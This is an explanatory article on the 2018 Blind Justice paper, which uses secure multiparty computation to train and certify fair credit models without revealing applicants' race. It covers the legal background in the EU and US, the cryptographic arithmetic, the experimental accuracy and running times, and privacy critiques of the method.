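# Blind Justice: training and certifying fair models with encrypted sensitive attributes

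## The legal conflict and the proposal to resolve it with encryption

*Blind Justice* (2018) proposed a way for a company and a public regulator to work together to train a machine-learning model to be fair or check whether it is. The computation uses people's race, gender and similar characteristics, but neither the company nor the regulator can read them. Niki Kilbertus, Adrià Gascón, Matt Kusner, Michael Veale, Krishna Gummadi and Adrian Weller wrote the paper. They worked at two Max Planck Institutes, the Alan Turing Institute, Cambridge, Warwick and University College London, and presented it on 13 July 2018 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Stockholm. According to a press notice from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, also titled *Blind Justice* (2018), the idea arose at the Alan Turing Institute. The title refers to the blindfolded figure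 of Justice, who decides without regard to a person's status. A model that ignores status can still produce very unequal results, and nobody can find that out without knowing who belongs to which group.

### The conflict, seen from one lender

A lender might use a model to decide who gets a car loan. Race is a sensitive attribute, meaning a personal characteristic for which the law restricts discrimination or data collection. Treating applicants differently because of their race is disparate treatment, or direct discrimination. The obvious way to avoid it is never to ask applicants their race or give it to the model.

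Leaving out the sensitive attribute does not prevent disparate impact, or indirect discrimination, where outcomes affect one group disproportionately without adequate justification. An applicant's address, job history and spending may together predict race quite well, and a model trained on them can reproduce a racial pattern even if it was never given the applicants' race. Kilbertus and colleagues give the example of car insurers, whose tracking devices record driving in such detail that the data might act as a proxy for attributes the insurer left out.

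To see whether it has this problem, the lender has to sort its applicants by race. Suppose it approves 60 of every 100 white applicants and 42 of every 100 Black applicants, so the second rate is 70 percent of the first. One common fairness test, the p%-rule, requires the lower group's acceptance rate to be at least p percent of the higher group's. This model passes with p set at 70 and fails with p set at 80. Failing does not by itself prove disparate impact, since the lender may be able to justify the gap. But if the lender leaves out race to avoid one kind of discrimination, it can compute neither rate, so it cannot detect the other kind or retrain the model to narrow the gap. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, both limits the collection of protected information and requires collecting some of it for monitoring, according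 to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's page *12 CFR Part 1002*.

Even where a lender is allowed to ask, applicants may not want to answer. Kilbertus and colleagues point out that people have no guarantee that the modeler, their term for the company that trains and uses the model, will use the answers to build a fair model rather than to disadvantage them. An honest modeler is also a risk, because a breach of its database would expose everyone in it.

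In Europe there was also a legal barrier. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which began to apply seven weeks before the Stockholm conference, sets stricter rules for "special categories" of data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not gender. A company can often justify using ordinary personal data by its "legitimate interests", weighed against those of the person concerned. That justification is not enough for the special categories, so the modeler will often need explicit, freely given consent. Such consent is difficult for a lender to obtain because an applicant who needs the money may not feel free to refuse.

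### From a trusted third party to joint computation

In 2017, Veale and Reuben Binns had already proposed that people give their sensitive attributes to a highly trusted third party, so that the modeler need not hold them. Kilbertus and colleagues accept that this may work well in some cases, but they object to two disclosures it requires. People must reveal their attributes to the third party, and even those who trust it may worry about hackers, as in the 2017 ransomware attack on Britain's National Health Service. The modeler must also reveal its model, which it may regard as intellectual property or have other business reasons to protect.

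Blind Justice instead proposes secure multiparty computation (MPC), a set of cryptographic methods that let several parties compute a result from their combined secret inputs and learn only that result. The computer scientist Andrew Yao posed the original puzzle in 1982. Two millionaires want to know which of them is richer, but neither will disclose his fortune. If their fortunes are $x_1$ and $x_2$, they need the value of a function $f(x_1, x_2)$ that equals 1 when $x_1 < x_2$ and 0 otherwise. An MPC protocol lets them compute this value by exchanging messages, and they learn nothing beyond what the value reveals. Each millionaire still learns whether the other's fortune is above or below his own, and no protocol can hide this because it follows from the result itself. The same limit will matter later, when the result is an entire trained model.

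In *Blind Justice*, a modeler and a regulator jointly compute a fairness check, a whole training run or a single prediction. The regulator is a public body, such as a data protection authority or an anti-discrimination agency, that wants only fair models in use. Each applicant splits the entry for her race into two secret shares, random-looking numbers that reveal the entry only when combined, and sends one to the modeler and the other to the regulator.

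### Certification, training and verification

Each applicant has non-sensitive features $x$, such as income; sensitive attributes $z$, such as race; and a label $y$ that the lender wants to predict, such as whether she repays. The model takes only $x$ as input, so two applicants with the same $x$ get the same decision whatever their race. This is how the design avoids disparate treatment. The sensitive attributes are used only beforehand, to train or test the model. In each of the three tasks that follow, an applicant's $z$ stays unreadable to everyone else, and the modeler keeps the model private.

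**Fairness certification** is for a lender that already has a model. Applicants send $x$ and $y$ to the regulator in readable form, and one share of $z$ to each party. The modeler does not see $x$ or $y$. It enters its model as a secret input, the two parties run the fairness test jointly, and both learn whether the model passed. If it did, the regulator issues a fairness certificate, which records that this particular model passed a stated test on stated data. The regulator also keeps a cryptographic fingerprint that lets it recognise the model later but not reconstruct it.

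In **fair model training**, the readable data, $x$ and $y$, go to the modeler instead, and the regulator gets only its shares of $z$. Together they adjust the model step by step so that it predicts repayment as well as it can while keeping the gap between the groups within a set limit. The modeler gets a model that is already certified, and the regulator sees neither the model nor the applicants' financial records.

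A dishonest lender could still have one model certified and use another. To address this, *Blind Justice* proposes **decision verification**. An applicant who has been refused a loan takes the refusal and her $x$ to the regulator. The modeler enters what it claims is the certified model, and the joint computation compares that model's fingerprint with the one on file. If they match, the computation runs the model on her $x$, and she and the regulator learn whether the certified model would have given the same answer. This check does not use her race. *Blind Justice* acknowledges that there is no simple technical way to stop a lender from swapping models. A lender that does so is caught only when someone challenges a decision on which the two models differ, so the protection depends on people who suspect something and complain.

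Cryptography does not strictly require a regulator. The applicants could run the computation with the modeler, but this would be far less efficient and all of them would have to be online at the same time, which is unrealistic for a lender with many customers. Blind Justice also aims to avoid burdening individuals, because those with the most to gain from fair models are often vulnerable. With a regulator, an applicant needs only a web browser, and her part in certification or training ends once she has sent her data.

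The proposal depends on the modeler and the regulator not colluding, because they could read everyone's race if they combined their shares. Kilbertus and colleagues assume that the regulator has no incentive to collude, and say that more sophisticated protocols would be necessary if it did. Their privacy proof also covers only semi-honest parties, which follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they see. The regulator therefore remains a trusted third party of a sort, since people have to trust it to keep its shares away from the modeler, even though they no longer have to trust it to guard a readable list of their attributes.

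Training is a second weak point. The modeler holds $x$ and $y$ in readable form, so if those features can stand in for race in a model, the modeler can also use them to guess an applicant's race. Blind Justice offers a variant in which applicants split all their data into shares, so that the modeler sees only the finished model. This takes about twice as much computation. The modeler also can't explore its data to help build a robust model, and the regulator can no longer check during verification that an applicant's information is correct.

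### European law since 2018

The legal barrier that Kilbertus and colleagues described is now lower. Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act allowed providers of high-risk AI systems (the companies that develop them) to process special-category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, replaced that paragraph with a broader permission in a new Article 4a. The new permission still covers providers of high-risk systems, and it also covers deployers of those systems (the organisations that use them) and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The newly covered groups may use it only for bias that is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and the article does not oblige them to look for such bias. The preamble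 bases the permission on the GDPR's exception for substantial public interest, so a lender that meets the conditions does not have to rely on consent.

Article 10(5) was one of the rules for high-risk systems, which the Omnibus postponed to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 4a is in the opening part of the Act, which already applies. A European lender can therefore use the permission today, more than a year before the Act requires it to examine its data for bias. The legislators intended this gap to give providers time to prepare.

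The permission comes with six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively.
- The data are subject to technical limits on re-use and to state-of-the-art security and privacy-preserving measures, including pseudonymisation.
- Strict controls, with documentation, restrict access to authorised people bound to confidentiality.
- Other parties do not receive the data or gain access to them.
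- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary.

The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a European digital-rights group, lists special-category processing among the areas where the Omnibus weakens or complicates safeguards. Organisations newly allowed to process this data must meet the same conditions as high-risk providers. But more organisations are now allowed to hold it, which increases the exposure to breaches and misuse that worried Kilbertus and colleagues.

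MPC fits the second condition well, but it is less clear whether it meets the fourth, because sending an applicant's share to the regulator might count as giving another party special-category data. One can argue that it doesn't, since the applicant sent the share herself and the regulator cannot read it. But Article 4a makes no exception for encrypted data or for public authorities, so a cautious lender would want an official answer before relying on that argument.

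Using MPC does not by itself take the processing outside the GDPR, which covers practically any operation on information about an identifiable person, including storing it and computing with it. One of the two parties holds $x$ and $y$ in the clear, and those are personal data under any interpretation. Each share of the race data looks like noise on its own, but the two together determine the applicant's entry, and the purpose of the protocol is to compute with that entry. One could argue that a single share is not personal data when the party holding it has no realistic means of obtaining the other, but that argument depends on contracts and legal powers as much as on mathematics, and it does not cover the joint computation. Article 4a likewise lists pseudonymisation and other privacy-preserving measures as conditions for processing special-category data, not as ways to take data out of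 that category. Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves data protection law in force, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The modeler and the regulator therefore still need a legal basis and must tell people what they are doing. MPC gives them a better case that the processing is secure and limited to what is necessary.

### American enforcement since 2025

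In the United States the other side of the conflict has weakened. An executive order of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule removing the "effects test" from Regulation B and stating that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The rule's effective date is 21 July, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a notice from GAO, Congress's audit office. In August the Federal Trade Commission, which has some authority over car lending, said it would bring no more disparate-impact claims but would still pursue disparate treatment under ECOA. According to American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026), other bodies that have dropped the doctrine include the Departments of Justice, Education, Labor and the Treasury and the federal employment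 and deposit-insurance agencies. In January 2026 the housing department proposed removing its own disparate-impact regulations and leaving the question to the courts (HUD, 2026).

Agencies cannot repeal statutes, however. Disparate impact is still written into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which governs employment, and the Supreme Court recognised it under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, according to *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule* by NCSHA, an association of state housing agencies. California, Illinois, New Jersey and New York have put it into state law, according to American Banker. The CFPB's rule also faces two lawsuits. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations filed the first in Washington on 27 May 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second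 on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). An American lender thus has less to fear from federal agencies than in 2018, but if it operates in one of those four states, it still has reason to measure its outcomes by race.

The agencies' stated reason for retreating bears on *Blind Justice*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, argues that disparate-impact liability pushes businesses into race-based decisions. Mortgage lenders make the same complaint in a suit against New Jersey's new rule, which they say forces them toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Kilbertus and colleagues regard a model as free of disparate treatment when race is not among its inputs. Their American critics would object to selecting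 a model because of its racial outcomes, which fair training does even when the race column is encrypted. Certification is easier to defend because it measures a model without altering it, but the FTC also condemns "race-based analysis of outcomes", which certification requires.

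## How the encrypted computation works and what the experiments found

The method in *Blind Justice* is useful only if a modeler and a regulator can train and test a model on a column of data that neither can read, in a reasonable time and without degrading the model. On secret shares, addition takes almost no time, multiplication needs preparation, and comparison and division are slow. Kilbertus and colleagues designed their training procedure around these constraints.

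### Adding and multiplying hidden numbers

To share a value $z$, an applicant's browser draws a random number $r$, sends $r$ to the regulator and sends $z-r$ to the modeler. The arithmetic wraps round at a fixed number $q$, as hours do on a clock. The paper uses $q=2^{64}$, but this example uses $q=16$. Suppose the applicant's entry is 1 and the browser draws 11. The modeler receives $1-11=-10$, which wraps round to 6. The regulator's 11 and the modeler's 6 add up to 17, which wraps round to the original entry, 1. The modeler learns nothing about the entry from its 6, because an entry of 0 and a draw of 10 would have produced the same share, and the browser was just as likely to draw 10 as 11.

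The modeler and the regulator can add shared values without communicating. If a second applicant's entry is 0, split into 9 and 7, the modeler adds $6+9=15$ and the regulator adds $11+7=18$, which wraps round to 2. Their totals add up to 17, which wraps round to 1. This is the number of applicants with an entry of 1, but neither party knows which applicant that is.

Multiplication is harder. The product of two shared numbers $x$ and $y$ includes terms that multiply one of the modeler's shares by one of the regulator's, and neither party can compute those alone. The solution is to prepare a multiplication triple in advance: two random numbers $a$ and $b$ and their product $c=ab$, all three in shares. The parties then reveal to each other only the differences $e=x-a$ and $f=y-b$. Because $a$ and $b$ are random, $e$ and $f$ look random too. The product follows from

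$$xy=(e+a)(f+b)=ef+fa+eb+c.$$

Both parties know $e$ and $f$, so each can work out its own share of the last three terms, and one of them (here the regulator) adds $ef$. With $x=1$ and $y=3$, again wrapping at 16, the numbers might be:

| | Modeler's share | Regulator's share | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| $y$ | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| $a$ | 7 | 13 | 4 |
| $b$ | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| $c=ab$ | 1 | 11 | 12 |
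| $e=x-a$ (revealed) | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| $f=y-b$ (revealed) | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| $xy$ | 15 | 4 | 3 |

The triples do not depend on anyone's data, so the parties can make them in an earlier "offline" phase, using slower cryptography. The "online" phase that follows is mostly ordinary integer arithmetic. In *SecureML* (2017), Mohassel and Zhang showed how to make triples for whole matrices at once and used them to train logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no predictions. Kilbertus and colleagues added a fairness constraint to that protocol.

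For comparisons, such as whether a hidden number is above zero, the protocol switches to garbled circuits, which Yao also invented. One party encrypts a small logic circuit and the other evaluates it without seeing the values inside. The joint program also cannot branch on a hidden value, because the branch taken would reveal the value. It has to run every possible branch, which rules out many ordinary algorithms.

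### A fairness constraint that two parties can check

Under the p%-rule, acceptance rates of 30 and 50 percent give a ratio of 60 percent, which fails the 80 percent version that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supports. If $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the acceptance rates of people whose sensitive attribute $z$ is 0 and 1, the rule is

$$100\cdot\min(r_0,r_1)\ \ge\ p\cdot\max(r_0,r_1).$$

This is easy to calculate but hard to train on. A small change to the model usually doesn't change who is accepted or rejected, so the ratio stays the same and provides no direction for training. The rule is also non-convex, so training by small improvements can get stuck far from the best solution.

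Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, replaced it with a stand-in. Krishna Gummadi is an author of both papers. The model gives each applicant a score $\theta^\top x$, a weighted sum of her features, and accepts her if the score is not negative. The stand-in limits the covariance between the sensitive attribute and the score, a measure of how far they rise and fall together:

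$$|A\theta|\le c,\qquad A=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i-\bar z)\,x_i^\top .$$

Here $n$ is the number of applicants, $\bar z$ is the average of $z$, and $A$ holds the covariance between the attribute and each feature. Suppose there are two features, with covariances of $-0.2$ and $0.1$. Weights of 1 and 1 give $A\theta=-0.1$, which breaks a limit of $c=0.05$. Weights of 1 and 2 give zero, because the second feature offsets the first. With several sensitive attributes, $A$ has one row for each, with its own limit.

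This form suits MPC well because the parties compute $A$ only once, and each later check takes just one multiplication per feature and attribute, however many applicants there are. Kilbertus and colleagues expect the same approach to work for other criteria, such as accepting equal shares of the people in each group who would repay, but the parties would then have to repeat the large calculation over all applicants at every training step.

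However, the stand-in is not equivalent to the p%-rule. Zero covariance means that the two groups have the same average score, but their acceptance rates can still differ widely. If four people in one group score $-3, 1, 1, 1$ and four in the other score $3, -1, -1, -1$, both averages are zero, but the model accepts three of the first group and one of the second. Zafar and colleagues found on real data that tightening $c$ narrows the gap, often with a small loss of accuracy. Still, $c$ does not translate into any particular $p$. The certification that Kilbertus and colleagues timed tests the stand-in, so a certificate from it would not establish that the model meets an 80 percent rule.

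Zafar and colleagues also solved the reverse problem, minimising the covariance while keeping the model's error within a set margin. They meant this for employers who can justify some disparate impact by business necessity but must keep it as small as possible. *Blind Justice* implements only the version with a fixed fairness limit.

### Training the model

Logistic regression turns each score $u$ into a probability with the sigmoid function, $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$, and training adjusts the weights $\theta$ until the probabilities fit the recorded labels. Zafar and colleagues handled the fairness constraint with a standard solver, sequential least squares programming (SLSQP). SLSQP solves a long series of smaller optimisation problems, which would take far too long in MPC. It also divides by quantities that depend on the data and can be very large or very small.

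Extreme values matter because Kilbertus and colleagues use fixed-point numbers, with 16 binary digits on each side of the point. Values above about 65,000 overflow, and values below about 0.000015 become zero. SLSQP's divisions easily produce both. Ordinary software uses floating-point numbers, which move the point to suit the size of the value. Kilbertus and colleagues didn't use them because multiplying two of them in MPC took more than 15 milliseconds at the time. One pass through a dataset of 16,384 people with 51 features needs about 1.7 million multiplications, which would take about seven hours at that speed if run one after another.

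Multiplying two fixed-point numbers doubles the number of digits after the point, so each party cuts the extra digits from its own share of the product. Mohassel and Zhang proved that the result is almost always off by at most one unit in the last digit. With their typical settings, the chance of any larger error in a whole training run was about 1 in 4,000.

In place of SLSQP, Kilbertus and colleagues use Lagrange multipliers, which turn the constraint into a penalty. Training minimises

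$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_\theta(x_i,y_i)+\lambda^\top\max\{|A\theta|-c,\,0\},$$

where $\ell_\theta$ measures how badly the model predicts one label and $\lambda$ sets the price of exceeding the limit. While the model breaks the constraint, $\lambda$ keeps rising, until reducing the excess is worth more than fitting the labels a little better. The calculation then runs as follows, with every intermediate value in shares:

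1. The parties compute $A$. A sum over tens of thousands of people could overflow, so they cut the data into blocks of size $b$, divide each block's result by $b$, add the blocks and multiply the total by $b/n$.
2. Starting with all weights at zero, they take a batch of 64 applicants, calculate their scores and apply an approximate sigmoid.
3. They compare the results with the applicants' labels to find the change in $\theta$ that would improve the predictions, averaged over the batch.
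4. They calculate $|A\theta|-c$. For each attribute over its limit, they raise $\lambda$ and work out the change in $\theta$ that would reduce the covariance.
5. They apply both changes and move on to the next batch. Over the whole run, the weight on prediction falls by half and the weight on the constraint rises elevenfold. At the end, only the modeler receives $\theta$.

Several of these steps involve division, which MPC can only approximate through a long series of simpler operations. Dividing by a power of two is the exception, because it just shifts the binary digits, much as dividing by 100 shifts decimal ones. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore used a batch size of 64 and cut each dataset down to the largest power of two it could fill, which can discard almost half the examples.

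The sigmoid also takes a lot of computation under encryption, so Blind Justice replaces it with Mohassel and Zhang's approximation, which consists of three straight lines: 0 for scores below $-\tfrac12$, $u+\tfrac12$ for scores between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$, and 1 for scores above $\tfrac12$. On a set of handwritten digits, Mohassel and Zhang's models reached 98.62 percent accuracy with this approximation and 98.64 percent with the true sigmoid. A fifth-degree polynomial reached only 84.64 percent, because its ends go to infinity instead of levelling out at 0 and 1. Kilbertus and colleagues also tried a closer approximation with ten segments, but it did not improve their results.

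The paper is inconsistent about who holds the readable training data. In the main text, the modeler holds the features and labels, but the algorithm listing includes them among the regulator's inputs. Kilbertus (2021) repeats the listing in his doctoral thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, although his step-by-step description there gives the data to the modeler. The listing is probably a mistake. The trained model would be the same either way, but under the listing the regulator, a public body, would hold every applicant's financial records.

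### Tying a certificate to one model

To fingerprint a certified model, the joint computation applies a cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, to the model's weights. The function turns an input of any length into a short string of digits, which the regulator keeps. Changing one weight slightly produces a completely different string, and finding another model with the same string is infeasible. The regulator also cannot recover the weights from the string, provided there are too many possible models to try them all. The hashing must happen inside MPC because the regulator is not allowed to see the weights and cannot rely on the modeler to hash the right ones.

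Kilbertus and colleagues' diagram of the protocol shows that when an applicant challenges a decision, the joint computation checks the hash and then the prediction. The hash check detects a modeler who enters an uncertified model, and the prediction check can detect a modeler who enters the certified model but used a different model to refuse the applicant.

The thesis leaves a gap in this scheme because, in its description of fair training, the regulator receives no output and so has no hash to use in a later challenge. The natural fix is to hash the weights as the last step of training, before the modeler receives them. Kilbertus and colleagues say hashing takes a fraction of a second, but they took that figure from Keller, Scholl and Smart (2013), *An architecture for practical actively secure MPC with dishonest majority*, rather than measuring it themselves.

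### Accuracy and fairness in the experiments

The experiments used five real datasets and one synthetic one. Adult contains census records for predicting income, Bank comes from a marketing campaign, and German covers credit risk. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, and SQF covers police stops in New York in 2012. Kilbertus and colleagues wrote a C++ program that runs the full MPC protocol and a Python program that imitates its rounding and approximations without encryption. All the accuracy results come from the Python program, so the paper reports no accuracy for a model trained under encryption. This should matter little if the two programs perform the same arithmetic, as the paper states.

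Blind Justice reports that training with Lagrange multipliers kept accuracy within 4 percentage points of the SLSQP baseline on all six datasets and at every fairness limit. As the limit tightened, the groups' acceptance rates converged at about the same pace as under SLSQP. The effect was clearest on the synthetic data, which was designed to show it. On Bank and SQF, accuracy rose at first as the constraint began to bind. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that the constraint kept the model from overfitting, but they did not establish the cause.

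Two of the real datasets are weak tests. German has only 200 test examples, so one example changes the accuracy by half a percentage point. In SQF, about 93 percent of the labels are positive, so a model that predicts a positive label for everyone is highly accurate and treats all groups equally. Both the new method and the baseline produced such a model under tight fairness limits.

Results were worst on COMPAS, which has seven sensitive attributes, one of them with only ten positive cases in the training data. The model had to satisfy a separate limit for each attribute, and as the limits tightened, it collapsed towards negative predictions for everyone sooner than the baseline did. A collapse was hard to avoid because the dataset also has only seven features. With $c$ near zero, the constraints amount to seven equations in seven weights. Unless some of the equations are redundant, the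 only solution is to set every weight to zero, which gives everyone the same prediction. A lender using a simple model to protect many groups at once could have the same problem.

Kilbertus and colleagues tested two other training methods. An interior-point barrier makes the penalty grow steeply as the model nears the limit, and its calculations often overflowed. Projected gradient descent removes from each training step the part that would change $A\theta$ for any attribute over its limit. It kept nearly all the accuracy and formally met the constraint, but in most cases the groups' acceptance rates still differed, because the method had only shrunk the weights. Dividing every weight by 100 leaves each score on the same side of zero, so the same people are accepted, but it also divides $A\theta$ by 100. For example, a model that accepts 30 percent of one group and 50 percent of another,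 with a covariance of 0.2, fails a limit of 0.01. After the division its covariance is 0.002, so it passes with the same acceptance rates. Ordinary training discourages this shrinking because small weights produce unconfident predictions, which the loss function penalises.

This is a more serious problem for certification than for training. A modeler that brings its own model could shrink the weights beforehand and obtain a certificate without changing any decisions. The regulator could close the loophole by having the joint computation count acceptances in each group. Counting would need one comparison per applicant, and a pass through the training data already makes at least that many to evaluate the sigmoid. It should therefore take no longer than one such pass, which took between about six seconds and eleven minutes on the five real datasets.

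### Running times

Kilbertus and colleagues timed the C++ program on a laptop, for certification and for ten epochs (passes through the data) of training. This is less training than in their accuracy experiments, where they used roughly 15,000 batches regardless of dataset size. Ten epochs contain only 2,560 batches for Adult and 80 for German. The last column gives the measured training times scaled up to roughly 15,000 batches.

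| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Certification | Training, 10 epochs | Training, 15,000 batches (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 16,384 | 51 | 802 ms | 43 min | 4.2 hours |
| Bank | 32,768 | 62 | 827 ms | 51 min | 2.5 hours |
| COMPAS | 4,096 | 7 | 288 ms | 7 min | 2.7 hours |
| German | 512 | 24 | 250 ms | 1 min | about 3 hours |
| SQF | 65,536 | 23 | 765 ms | 111 min | 2.7 hours |

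Encrypted training is several orders of magnitude slower than training without encryption, but a lender that updates its credit model a few times a year could let it run overnight.

These times exclude the offline phase, for which Kilbertus and colleagues cite Mohassel and Zhang's measurements. Two large cloud servers on a local network took 7.9 seconds to make the triples for 10,000 examples, 100 features and two epochs. With one server on each coast of the United States, they took 420 seconds because they had to exchange 1.9 gigabytes. The work grows in proportion to the number of examples, features and epochs, so a full run on Adult would need about 25 times as much. That would take around three minutes locally, or nearly three hours from coast to coast, with 47 gigabytes exchanged.

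Distance also slows the online phase, since the parties exchange messages for every batch. Mohassel and Zhang's online training on a million examples took 150 seconds over the local network and about 6,600 seconds across the country. Blind Justice gives no timings for a modeler and a regulator in different places, as they would normally be. But its software was far from the fastest possible. Mohassel and Zhang's servers completed online training without a fairness constraint on 60,000 examples with 784 features in 8.9 seconds.

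## Two objections: the model can leak, and the certificate can prove too little

In fair training, MPC reveals a whole model, which depends on the applicants' race entries. *Blind Justice* aims to hide those entries from everyone but the applicants. But as Kilbertus and colleagues explain in an appendix, its proof shows only that whatever a party could infer from watching the protocol run, it could also infer from its own input and output. The proof can therefore hold even if the finished model gives away someone's race.

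### "The wrong guarantee"

Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2019) describe *Differentially Private Fair Learning* as "directly inspired" by Blind Justice and share its aim, but they call MPC "the wrong guarantee" if the worry is that the model will leak an individual's race to the company. They want the company to be able to infer no more about an applicant's race than if she had declined to state it.

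Their example is a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes and stores it as a set of training examples. If race is one of the features, a company that receives the model can read the race of everyone in that set, even if the MPC protocol works perfectly. It can do so even when race is unrelated to everything else in the data and the company could not have guessed it.

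The example fits Blind Justice imperfectly, because logistic regression stores one weight per feature and no training examples, and race is not among the features. Jagielski and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that the same problem can arise when race is not an input. The fairness constraint in Blind Justice provides one such case.

### What a fairly trained model reveals

The following is a derivation from the paper's formulas, not a published result. Suppose there is one sensitive attribute, training finds the exact optimum, and the fairness limit binds, so that $|A\theta|=c$. At that point any change that would improve the predictions would also break the limit. In symbols,

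$$\nabla L(\theta)=-\lambda\, s\, A^\top,$$

where $L$ is the average prediction loss, $\lambda$ is the price of exceeding the limit and $s$ is the sign of $A\theta$. The modeler has the features, the labels and the finished weights, so it can calculate the left-hand side. That gives it the direction of $A$, the list of covariances between race and each feature, which the protocol had kept in shares.

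The modeler can also work out the size of the covariances. Multiplying both sides by the weights gives $\theta^\top\nabla L=-\lambda c$, and $c$ is public. In the earlier two-feature example, the covariances were $-0.2$ and $0.1$, and weights of 1 and 1.5 exactly met the limit of 0.05. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.4, which the modeler doesn't know. The modeler calculates a gradient of $(-0.08,\ 0.04)$ and multiplies it by the weights to get $-0.02$, so $\lambda$ must be $0.02/0.05=0.4$. Dividing the gradient by 0.4 then gives $-0.2$ and $0.1$. Covariances of $0.2$ and $-0.1$ would produce the same gradient, but general knowledge of the population would often be enough to tell which pair is right.

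Most of this information is about groups. A lender that learns how race and income are related among its applicants does not learn any one applicant's race. But if only one applicant has a certain occupation, and the model has a feature for it, the covariance between that feature and race is positive if her race entry is 1 and negative if it is 0, which reveals her race.

Real training stops short of the exact optimum, so the gradient would reveal the covariance less precisely. If the limit does not bind, the gradient is zero and the modeler learns little else. With several attributes, the gradient mixes their covariances together. How much the model can leak also depends on the amount of data. The model for Adult has 51 weights of 32 bits each, or 1,632 bits, which is far too few to encode the entries of 16,384 people. The model for German has 768 bits, more than one for each of its 512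 people.

### Differential privacy and its price

Jagielski and colleagues propose differential privacy, which adds randomness so that the published result depends very little on any one person's data. Let $D$ be the non-sensitive data, and let $Z$ and $Z'$ be two versions of the race column that differ in one person's entry. A training method $M$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private in the sensitive attributes if, for every set $O$ of possible models,

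$$P[M(D,Z)\in O]\ \le\ e^{\epsilon}\,P[M(D,Z')\in O]+\delta .$$

Suppose $\delta$ is zero and a lender knows the race of every applicant but one, who it thinks is 50 percent likely to be Black. After seeing the model, the lender can raise that estimate to at most 52.5 percent if $\epsilon$ is 0.1, 73 percent if $\epsilon$ is 1, and over 99 percent if $\epsilon$ is 5. A method can therefore be differentially private but protect almost nothing if $\epsilon$ is large.

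Even a small $\epsilon$ does not stop the lender from guessing race from other data. If postcodes match race perfectly, a differentially private model may reveal that correlation, and the lender can then infer the race of all its customers. Jagielski and colleagues accept this, because the lender could have made the same inference about any one applicant even if she had withheld her answer. In the derivation above, differential privacy would leave the link between race and income largely visible but obscure the covariance for the unique occupation.

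They offer two algorithms, both aimed at equalized odds, which requires the groups to have the same false positive rate and the same true positive rate. The simpler one trains an ordinary model without race, counts the people in each combination of group, label and prediction, and adds noise to the counts. It then calculates how often to change decisions in each group to bring the rates together. The noise is typically about $2/\epsilon$ people per count, or 20 people if $\epsilon$ is 0.1. That hardly matters in a group of thousands, but it is larger than the count itself for the COMPAS attribute that has only ten positive cases. This algorithm also needs each applicant's race when it makes a decision, which is disparate treatment.

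The second algorithm avoids that. It runs a repeated game in which a "learner" chooses the best model under the current penalties and an "auditor" raises the penalties where the groups' error rates differ. Both moves include randomness, and the final decision rule picks at random among the models from all the rounds. Without privacy, more rounds would bring the result as close as desired to the best fair model. With privacy, every extra round uses the race data again, so all the rounds need more noise. Leaving aside the number of groups and the complexity of the model, the cost grows with

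$$\nu\approx\frac{B}{q\sqrt{m\epsilon}},$$

where $m$ is the number of people, $q$ is the share of them in the smallest combination of group and label, and $B$ is a cap on the penalties. The error rate is at most $2\nu$ above that of the best fair model, and the gap between groups exceeds its target by at most $(1+2\nu)/B$. Halving $\epsilon$ therefore takes twice as many people for the same guarantee. If the smallest combination is a tenth of the size, it takes a hundred times as many. A higher $B$ tightens the limit on unfairness but allows more error.

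Jagielski and colleagues tested both algorithms on about 2,000 records of American communities, predicting which ones had high rates of violent crime. The first achieved good accuracy and fairness at meaningful levels of privacy. The second did not, though they expect it would with about 20,000 records. They conclude that a ban on using race in decisions "might be extremely burdensome" for anyone who also wants differential privacy and has little data. Blind Justice imposes that ban, and although three of its five real datasets have close to 20,000 examples or more, a small lender might have fewer.

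### Leaks from repeated checks

Certification can also leak sensitive attributes, even though the modeler receives no new model. Hamman, Chen and Dutta (2023), in *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?*, studied companies where a compliance team holds the race data and tells the developers the gap in acceptance rates for each model they submit. A developer who submits a model that accepts only one person learns that person's group from the sign of the gap. Two ordinary models that differ only in their decision on that person would look less suspicious, and the change in the gap between them reveals the same information. With about as many queries as there are people, the developers can solve a system of linear equations for everyone's group, and they need far fewer if one group is very small. As a remedy, Hamman and colleagues make the answers differentially private by adding noise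 tuned to the particular dataset.

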